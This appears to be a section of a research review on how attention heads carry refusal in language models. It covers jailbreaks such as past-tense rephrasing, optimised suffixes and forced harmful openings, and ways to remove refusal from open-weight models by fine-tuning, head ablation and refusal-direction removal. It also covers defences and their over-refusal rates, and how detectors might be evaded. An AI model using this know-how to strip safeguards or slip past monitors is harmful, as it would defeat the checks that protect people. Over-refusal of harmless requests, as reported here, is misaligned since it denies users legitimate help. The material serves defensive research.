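Baselines for these models also vary between papers. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the three papers report starting rates of 0%, 32% and 45%, presumably because they used different judges and sampling settings. A drop "below 10%" is therefore hard to interpret without a starting rate measured the same way.

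The cliff may also occur only in certain reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that refusal developed gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, and they warn that results from distilled models may not transfer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that turning reasoning on or off changed the share of requests declined by at most 1.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

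## Defences built on safety heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, developers could try to make it depend on many. They could also weaken the heads that help a jailbreak succeed, or leave the model unchanged and monitor its heads' activity to detect harmful requests. Researchers have tried all three approaches with good results against standard jailbreaks. The evidence is weaker on whether choosing the right heads produced these gains, and weaker still on how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows about them.

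### Training with half the heads switched off

Huang and colleagues tried to spread refusal over more heads with attention-head dropout, which switches heads off at random during further fine-tuning. For each batch of harmful requests, each head in every layer has a 50% chance of being switched off. The method doubles the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. After training, all heads work normally again.

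Suppose a model refuses when its heads' contributions towards refusal total more than 1. In one version of the model, a single head contributes 2. Dropout removes that head half of the time, which leaves no refusal signal. In another version, ten heads contribute 0.2 each, and dropout doubles the contribution of each head it keeps to 0.4. The total falls below 1 only if fewer than three heads remain, which happens about 5% of the time. The two versions behave identically with all heads active, but training penalises the first far more often.

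Huang and colleagues minimised

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_H}\left[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,0.5}(y\mid x)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_B}\left[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,0}(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\theta,\beta}$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and a dropout rate of $\beta$. The set $D_H$ contains 256 harmful instructions and $D_B$ contains harmless ones from a public collection called Alpaca. In both sets, the target reply $y$ is what the model itself originally wrote. The models therefore practised giving their usual replies, but with about half of their heads missing when the request was harmful. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the harmless examples received 80% of the weight.

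Huang and colleagues trained the four chat models they used for ablation and tested them with the four automated attacks from their jailbreak comparison: two versions of AutoDAN (the genetic algorithm), SI-GCG (optimised suffixes) and the adaptive attack. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies before and after training, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive attack |
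|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

Training reduced the models' general ability only slightly. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, most scores changed by less than two points. The largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on school science questions. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether the small losses came from dropout or from their narrow choice of harmless examples.

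They also checked how often the models refused harmless requests (over-refusal), using OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of such requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. Training had not simply made the models more cautious about everything. The refusal rate rose from 79% to 81% in Llama-2, but it fell from 63% to 60% in Llama-3 and from 14.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2, and stayed at 54% in Qwen.

But the models may have become more cautious about anything that looks like a jailbreak. A model that refused every request that had a garbled suffix or was wrapped in an elaborate story would do well against the four attacks without changing its over-refusal rate on plain requests. Putting harmless requests into the attack prompts would test for this.

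### Dropout or more refusal training?

Huang and colleagues don't report fine-tuning on the same data with all heads active, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from dropout. Ten passes through 256 refusals might have produced much of the improvement without it. They mention that lower dropout rates, 0.1 and 0.3, could cause overfitting and a notable loss of ability, but give no attack results at those rates.

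The best evidence that dropout spread refusal more widely is that the retrained models gave harmful answers less readily when their top-ranked heads were masked. This comparison lacks the same control, and the training set-up suggests another explanation. Heads were dropped only on harmful requests, so disturbed attention outputs always occurred with replies to those requests, which were mostly refusals. The models may have learned to refuse whenever their heads are disturbed, whatever the request. Asking the retrained models harmless questions with the same heads masked would show whether this happened.

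Dropout also disabled no part of the feed-forward networks. Fine-tuning could have made refusal depend less on any particular head by making it depend more on those networks, where Zong and colleagues' transplants suggest that much of safety training already acts. That would make a model more robust to losing heads, but it would not mean that more heads take part in refusal.

The interpretation of the attack results also depends on whether the attacks searched for new prompts against the retrained models, because a prompt tuned to one set of weights may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the defence. Huang and colleagues ran the attacks' published code, which suggests that they searched for new prompts, but they don't say so. They also kept the original settings, including keyword checks during the search, and applied Llama Guard only to the final results. A search that stops at the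 first reply without a refusal phrase may end on an evasive answer when a longer search would have found a harmful one. The near-zero rates therefore apply to these attacks at their usual strength.

### Rescaling the heads behind one jailbreak

Park and colleagues designed ASGuard (Activation-Scaling Guard) specifically to fix models that refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer when the user asks how people did the same thing in the past.

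To find the heads involved, Park and colleagues took 100 requests from JailbreakBench and rephrased each of them 20 times in the past tense and 20 times in the present. GPT-4.1 judged the replies. They then compared requests that a model refused only in the present tense with requests that it refused in both. They estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to the model's reply by multiplying the difference in activation between the past-tense and present-tense versions by the average effect of a small change at points between the two. They selected the 7 to 11 heads per model that stood out only when the jailbreak succeeded.

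Zeroing these heads had reduced attack success only modestly, so Park and colleagues rescaled their outputs instead:

$$H' = H \odot s$$

Here $H$ is a head's output before the output matrix, $s$ is a list with one factor for each entry, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. If the output is (0.6, 2.0, −0.4) and the factors are (1, 0.1, 1), the result is (0.6, 0.2, −0.4), which shrinks the second entry and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts only the factors, about 1,400 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, until the model tends to refuse the rephrased requests. Developers can then multiply the factors into the output matrix, so the change adds no computation when the model runs.

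In a second stage, which they call preventative fine-tuning, Park and colleagues hold a stronger version of the factors fixed while they train the rest of the model to refuse. With the vulnerable heads suppressed, the model has to learn another way to refuse. Park and colleagues then remove the factors, and what the model learned should remain.

The next table shows the results in per cent. The over-refusal columns give the share of OR-Bench-Hard-1K requests that each model refused.

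| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, scaling only | Attack success, ASGuard | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, scaling only | Over-refusal, ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 13 | 8 | 28.9 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 37 | 8 | 12.9 | 42.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 | 26 | 19 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 | 17 | 9 | 43.5 | 48.8 | 69.2 |

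After fine-tuning, every model scored within 0.2 points of its original result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scaling alone had lowered Gemma's score from 72.2 to 50.3, so fine-tuning was necessary for that model.

With ASGuard, Llama's refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 29% to 67% and Qwen's from 13% to 71%, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that the method minimises over-refusal. The rates may have risen partly because the fine-tuning objective contains only refusals, whereas Huang and colleagues gave most of the weight to ordinary answers.

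Park and colleagues' overall score obscures much of this over-refusal because it averages the drop in attack success with a measure of side effects, in which over-refusal is one of three parts. ASGuard scores 58.8 on Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of 30% refusals and 70% chat scores 58.7, although the resulting model refused 98.5% of the harmless requests. Park and colleagues call that model practically unusable.

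ASGuard compares well with ordinary fine-tuning in some models. In OLMo, ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture lowered attack success to 8%, about the same as ASGuard's 9%, but raised over-refusal to 92%, compared with 69% for ASGuard. In Llama, ordinary fine-tuning lowered attack success from 42% to 3% without any intervention on heads. This result shows how much refusal training alone can do against at least one jailbreak, which makes the missing control in Huang and colleagues' experiment more important.

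### Do the selected heads matter?

Park and colleagues tested this in Llama by repeating the whole procedure with ten random heads from outside the circuits they had traced. Attack success fell to 5% and over-refusal rose to 89%, compared with 8% and 67% for the selected heads. In this model at least, the selected heads weren't necessary for stopping the jailbreak, but using them seems to have limited over-refusal. The comparison covers only one random set, and another might have caused less over-refusal.

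The method also worked against jailbreaks that do not involve tense. After training on past-tense requests, Llama answered 1% of requests with optimised suffixes, down from 15%. Against LogiBreak, which restates requests in formal logic, the rate fell from 30% to 15%. Park and colleagues also trained a separate model against each of these attacks, using heads traced for that attack, and these models answered 1% and 13% of requests respectively. Repairing attack-specific heads therefore gained little over repairing the heads for past-tense requests. A general increase in caution would explain this better than a precise repair, and the over-refusal rates also support this explanation.

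The results for past-tense requests may also be somewhat optimistic, because Park and colleagues drew both the training and the test requests from JailbreakBench. A model could learn to refuse these particular requests without learning to refuse harmful past-tense requests in general. The tests with other attacks make it unlikely that memorisation explains all of the results.

Some evidence suggests that the original route to the jailbreak changed. When Park and colleagues traced the circuits again in the retrained Llama, ten of the eleven vulnerable heads no longer appeared. But the heads still carried information about tense. A simple classifier reading one of them distinguished past from present 73.4% of the time, slightly more often than before. Apparently the model still represents tense, but this no longer leads it to answer. Tracing the random-head version to see whether its circuits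 changed too would be a useful check on this interpretation.

### Reading heads as an alarm

A detector runs the request through the model without changing its weights, reads the internal activations, and can block the reply before the first word. It can read heads that play no part in refusal, as long as their activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Wei and colleagues found such differences in nearly every head of Llama-2, so detection is easier than finding heads that control refusal.

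Yin and colleagues built their detector to test whether information about harm survives a jailbreak. They record what each component $h$ writes at the end of the request and compare it with what that component usually writes on harmless prompts:

$$z_h = \frac{o_h\cdot \hat r-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}, \qquad Z=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }m} z_h$$

Here $\hat r$ is again the refusal direction, and $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the component's score on harmless prompts. The detector uses only components whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3. It averages the $m$ highest values and raises an alarm if $Z$ exceeds a threshold.

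Averaging only the $m$ highest values can make the detector resistant to attacks that suppress some heads. Suppose four components have values of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, and $m$ is 2, so $Z$ is 2.75. If a jailbreak lowers the first component to −2, the average of all four falls from 2.4 to 1.1, but $Z$ falls only to 2.25 because the next highest component replaces the suppressed one.

This protection depends on $m$ being small, which it often isn't. The best setting for Gemma-2-27B used 38 of 952 components, but the one for Llama-3-8B used 875 of 1,055. (Llama-3-8B has only 1,024 heads, so the count apparently includes other parts of the network.) The Llama-3-8B detector therefore works more by combining signals from most of the model than by reading a few special heads.

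Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't adjust any weights, but it still needs labelled examples to select the components, $m$ and the threshold. They tested it on ten public datasets, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and measured Macro-F1, which accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over all the prompts, the detector scored 0.888 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.797 when the model's own refusals served as the detector. WildGuard, a classifier trained for this purpose, scored 0.880. With the other six models, the detector scored between 0.752 and 0.860.

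The Llama-3-8B detector has a small overall lead over WildGuard, although WildGuard did slightly better on all three collections of jailbreak prompts. The detector did better on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with users, scoring 0.804 against WildGuard's 0.707.

The comparison with the model's own refusals is more informative about whether harm remains visible inside the model. On SALAD-Bench, one of the jailbreak collections, Gemma-2-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector 0.976. The model's activations clearly contain information that its replies don't reflect. It is less certain what that information represents, because the detector could be picking up harmful content, the style of a jailbreak or both. Yin and colleagues divided the score among the words of one role-play prompt that asked for a copyrighted film script. In all three models they examined, words that named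 the film and the script raised the score. The scene-setting words raised it in some places and lowered it in others, so the prompt's style also seems to contribute.

False alarms are a serious weakness. The Llama-3-8B detector flagged 58% of the difficult but harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard-1K. That is fewer than the 67% that the model itself refused and the 95% flagged by GradientCuff, another method that needs no training. But a provider would normally run a detector alongside the model's own refusals, so a user would get an answer only if both allowed it. The detector could make this combined system safer, but it couldn't reduce the model's over-refusal.

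### One head for images and text

Similar detectors exist for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a simple classifier on each head's output as the model was about to generate its first token. It reports that many heads could distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones.

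*One Head to Rule Them All* (NeurIPS 2025) describes Oh Defense, a detector that relies on a single head. The paper reports that it stopped more than 98% of unsafe inputs and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of safe ones, with no additional training. The project page, AIASLab's *Oh Defense*, lists four model families, including LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. The detector measures a "deflection angle", or how far a hidden state turns. This is presumably the angle between the hidden state with the head working normally and the hidden state with the head disturbed, much like the angles in Zhou and colleagues' dataset-level score. The developers set the threshold by comparing the angles for harmful image-text pairs with those for harmless pairs.

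Whether these low error rates are good enough in practice depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. A detector that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 98 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. A provider might accept this if an alarm leads to a second check, but probably not if it blocks the user immediately.

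The project page describes using one collection, VLSafe, to choose the head, set the threshold and demonstrate detection. Success on those prompts could overstate how well the detector works on new ones. The page also lists JailbreakV-28K, a separate collection of jailbreaks, which provides a more independent test.

Yin and colleagues tested fixed collections of prompts that nobody had designed to keep $Z$ below the threshold. Their results therefore show that attacks aimed at refusal tend to leave a detectable signal, but not that the signal is hard to suppress. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could look for prompts that avoid both a refusal and an alarm. A detector that reads one head might be easier to evade than one that combines hundreds, depending on how easily a prompt can change that head's signal without losing its harmful meaning. The descriptions of Oh Defense do not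 mention an attack of this kind. A convincing test would let the attacker see the score and use it to search for prompts that evade detection, then measure how many still produced useful harmful answers without setting off the alarm.

### Attackers who can edit the weights

The company that hosts a model can run a detector on every request, and users can't switch it off, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the detector out. Yin and colleagues' detector and Oh Defense therefore protect only against harmful prompts, and only where the operator chooses to use them. Attention-head dropout and ASGuard change the model's weights, so their effects remain in every copy, though anyone who can edit those weights can try to reverse the effects.

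Park and colleagues tested ASGuard only against prompts. Huang and colleagues' masking experiment is a limited test of resistance to edited weights. It suggests that an attacker zeroing heads to break refusal would need to zero more of them after the retraining. This could matter in practice, because zeroing more heads further damages the model's general ability.

Dropout prepares a model for heads that contribute nothing, but not necessarily for heads that work against refusal. In the earlier example with ten heads that contribute 0.2 each, zeroing three lowers the total from 2 to 1.4, and the model still refuses. Reversing the same three contributions lowers the total to 0.8, and the model complies. Uniform attention can cause such a reversal. Zhou and colleagues tested uniform attention on the same Llama-2 model that Huang and colleagues retrained, so repeating the test on the retrained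 version would allow a direct comparison.

Spreading refusal over more heads does not obviously protect a model against deletion of the refusal direction, because deletion removes every head's output along that direction. Huang and colleagues computed a new refusal direction for each retrained model, but they used it only to rank the model's heads and report no test of deleting it.

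## What the results mean for safety fine-tuning of open-weight models

Ablating an attention head means changing a model's weights or internal activations, which users can't do through a chat window. The results therefore apply directly to open-weight models and indirectly to models that a company runs on its own computers. Experiments on open models help explain why some jailbreak prompts work, and closed models may have similar weaknesses.

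Paid fine-tuning services fall between open-weight models and closed models that customers can't fine-tune. The company updates a closed model on training examples the customer supplies. This can weaken refusal, but the customer can't choose which heads to change, and the company can inspect both the examples and the resulting model. The developer of an open-weight model can't inspect the changes users make to downloaded copies or recall those copies.

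In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker has full access to the weights and activations and can try many settings. They count an attack as successful only if the model answers more harmful requests and keeps most of its ability. In their main results, they allowed accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to fall by at most a tenth of its original value. Without that limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%, which left the model with little use. Few of the head-ablation experiments meet this standard.

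### Other ways to remove refusal

Fine-tuning can remove refusal with very little data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the best-known early case in 2023. According to Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), ten harmful examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning were enough to remove the safety behaviour from a commercial model.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with answers and measured the attack success rate during training. The rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training the same model on harmless data, to summarise conversations, also raised the rate, to 23.4%.

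Newer models are no harder to alter. Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks, eight of which involved fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five trained to resist tampering. They scored replies with StrongREJECT, which rates how willing, specific and convincing a harmful answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while keeping the model's loss of ability within the study's limit. A smaller trial with Llama-3-70B produced a score of 0.93, so size did not protect that model.

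Deleting the refusal direction requires no training, and Arditi and colleagues showed that it works in models of many sizes. Head ablation has been less reliable, because its effect depends heavily on the model, the prompt format and the choice of heads. An attacker who can ablate heads can also fine-tune the model or delete the direction, and would have little reason to ablate heads instead.

Head ablation adds little practical risk at present. It is more useful as an explanation of why refusal is easy to remove than as an attack. It also gives developers another test of their defences, because a model that withstands fine-tuning might still stop refusing harmful requests when someone disables a few heads.

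### How common altered models have become

In May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with the refusal direction removed, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News. Other counts use different definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that 11,598 of the more than 700,000 models on the site lack safeguards, regardless of how the safeguards were removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers.

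These totals are approximate. 10a Labs, for instance, classified pages with a single pass of a language model and did not check the results by hand. The growth is better established than any one total. 10a Labs counted about 89 new altered models a month before a program that automates the removal appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article published in The Irish Times, describes how Financial Times reporters removed a Meta model's safeguards in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

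Taking down an altered model doesn't remove it from circulation, because altered models have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually under other accounts. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts the models from one of these accounts, but copies remain available elsewhere.

10a Labs describes direction removal, fine-tuning and merging one model with another, but not head ablation. About 21% of the original models come with no information about how their makers altered them, so some makers may have used head ablation, but nothing in the census suggests that it is common.

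People run these models on private computers, so it is harder to find out what they do with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend the models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. These figures describe what the software appears to be for and don't measure how much harm anyone has done with it.

The danger of removing refusal also depends on what the model can do and how much it refused in the first place. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), commissioned by the British government, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary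 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so an attacker would have had no refusal to remove for tasks like this.

Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, found similar gaps in a pilot test of 27 models. Two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. But across all 27 models, including those two, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research. The test tried each prompt once, without a jailbreak. Altering a model makes it comply far more reliably, but many intact models already comply when given a plausible story.

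### Few tokens and few heads

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training is shallow because it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. To measure this, they took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and compared a chat model with its base model at each position $k$:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

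Zhou and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to score heads. The same measure, taken between the chat model's next-token predictions and its base model's, was much larger at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, in both Llama-2 and Gemma. Once the answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

Safety training is weak if it only makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and, having started, completes it with probability 0.95, so the chance of a full harmful answer is 0.855. If safety training lowers only the first probability, to 0.01, the chance falls to 0.0095 and the model looks safe, but anyone who can force the opening raises the chance to 0.95.

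Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, attack success rose from near zero to over 50%. The Llama-2 base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When its replies were forced to begin with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model apparently already has most of what refusal requires after the opening.

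The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. Each of the 256 training examples paired a harmful request with a refusal, and in half of them the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

| Attack | Requests | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens forced | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
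| First 40 tokens forced | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model's score on a test of ordinary helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Harmful fine-tuning still broke its refusal, though often less completely than in the original model. Extending refusal beyond the start of the reply helps more against adversarial prompts and forced openings than against someone who retrains the weights.

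*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100, compared with standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies the claim that safety is shallow. It reports that when the marker that normally opens the model's turn is inserted partway through a harmful reply, activations at that marker distinguish the reply from harmless text, and do so more clearly as the reply grows longer. The model can therefore still detect harm deep into an answer that it continues to write.

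Safety training could affect only the first few tokens of a reply without refusal depending on only a few attention heads, and the reverse is also possible. A model could have hundreds of heads that all act only on the first token, or a single head that stops harmful text at any point in the reply.

In Llama-2, the two overlap only partly. Zhou and colleagues' single-request score gives higher values to heads that affect the opening of a reply, but disrupting the safety head also made the model less likely to recover after a forced opening. The head therefore also contributes to the later part of the reply, which Qi and colleagues describe as only lightly protected.

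The two weaknesses could share a cause in the training objective. Once one route to a refusal makes it nearly certain, the objective gives almost no reward for learning a second. Qi and colleagues make a similar point about tokens. A model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Huang and colleagues' head dropout closely resembles Qi and colleagues' training, but it removes attention heads instead of inserting harmful text. To test whether either method fixes both problems, researchers could disrupt the safety head in Qi and colleagues' retrained model and force harmful openings on the models trained with head dropout.

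### Making refusal survive edits

One approach trains models to give longer refusals. Standard refusals are short and alike, which may make their common direction easy to find. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) replaces them with replies that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and explain why. The training set covered 4,289 harmful prompts. After the researchers removed the refusal direction (commonly called "abliteration"), refusal rates were still 92.7% in Llama-2-7B, 90.9% in Qwen2.5-3B and 96.7% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

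These are strong results against one kind of edit in small models. Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions can control refusal, so an attacker who knew about the defence might remove more than one. The edits also damaged the models somewhat. In Llama-2, for example, removing the direction lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 46.4 to 41.8. Some of the protection may therefore come from making the attack more destructive to the model.

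Other defences edit the weights after training. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to read them correctly. After the refusal direction was removed, Llama-3-8B's refusal score was 2.16 points higher with the defence than without it, and Gemma-2-9B's was 14.70 points higher. But Gemma's rate of harmful output stayed about the same, so the extra refusals didn't help much, and its general ability suffered more than Llama's. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) presents another method that needs no retraining and notes that most existing defences do need it.

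Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for an attack by simulating one. The best-known version, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will do better. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

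where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $a(\theta)$ for the parameters after a simulated attack $a$, and $A$ for the set of attacks. The second term penalises changes to ordinary behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The method depends on how well the simulated attacks resemble real ones. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B reduced the worst StrongREJECT score by only 0.12. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, although 0.08 of that loss came from failing to give answers in the required format. They also built seven defences and applied them to three models, but none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Tuning the defences helped against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. In Qwen3-8B, for example, a tuned defence called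 Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07, but an attacker with the weights can train for longer.

Defences against fine-tuning can also fail when the attacker uses another method. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two of these defences, including TAR. Direction removal and forced openings raised attack success from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Including direction removal in training lowered the success of these attacks by only 10% to 20%.

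Qi and colleagues had more success with a different constraint, which penalised changes to the first five tokens of a reply during fine-tuning. It reduced the attack success rate after training on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. This could protect a fine-tuning service, where the company controls the training, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave the constraint out.

### Removing the knowledge instead of protecting the refusal

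All these defences leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep it from being used. Developers can instead remove the relevant text before pre-training, so that the model can provide little dangerous information even if its refusals are disabled. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone cause harm. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of pre-training documents, and filtering used less than 1% of the total computation.

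The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material but as well as before on other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training methods, which several hundred steps or fewer can usually undo.

Disabling heads or deleting the refusal direction should do little to such a model, because neither operation adds knowledge. But when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, as a model with a search tool could. Another method, which disrupts internal processing of harmful text, helped with this weakness, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with information in the prompt. Their models were small by current standards, and multiple-choice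 questions are an indirect measure of dangerous ability.

Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised facts, but it would do much less against abusive messages or fraud, which mostly require ordinary language skills. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago also warned, in the article carried by The Irish Times, that a model trained without dangerous material may fail to detect when someone is using it for harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes filtering as more robust than other safeguards for open-weight models, but calls the available techniques immature overall.

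Hadley recommends that developers try to remove their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results. He knows of no major open-weight release that has included such a test. The test could include head ablation alongside fine-tuning and direction removal, which are more likely attacks.

### The case for models that don't refuse

Altered models also have legitimate uses. Security teams need to reproduce attacks to defend against them, and a model that refuses to write attack code hinders this work. Researchers quoted by WXXI News also mention catching criminals and simulating terrorist plots for police training. The developer of one removal program argues that a few large companies now decide what is acceptable, and that giving only the powerful unrestricted access to AI would entrench their position.

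A company opened a hosted service for altered models in 2026, so users no longer need to download or modify anything. According to SC Media, the company's co-founder says the service lets defenders move as fast as possible by imitating attackers. The service offers optional moderation, but it launched without the robust identity checks it needs to ensure that only defenders use it. Security firms disagree about whether such models are needed, and some prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

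The argument for open weights is broader and stronger than the argument for distributing models that don't refuse. Open models let organisations keep data private and control the systems they run, and Hadley supports publishing weights for these reasons, though he warns about altered copies. The attention-head experiments also depended on access to weights, but researchers could run them on their own machines without publishing an altered model.
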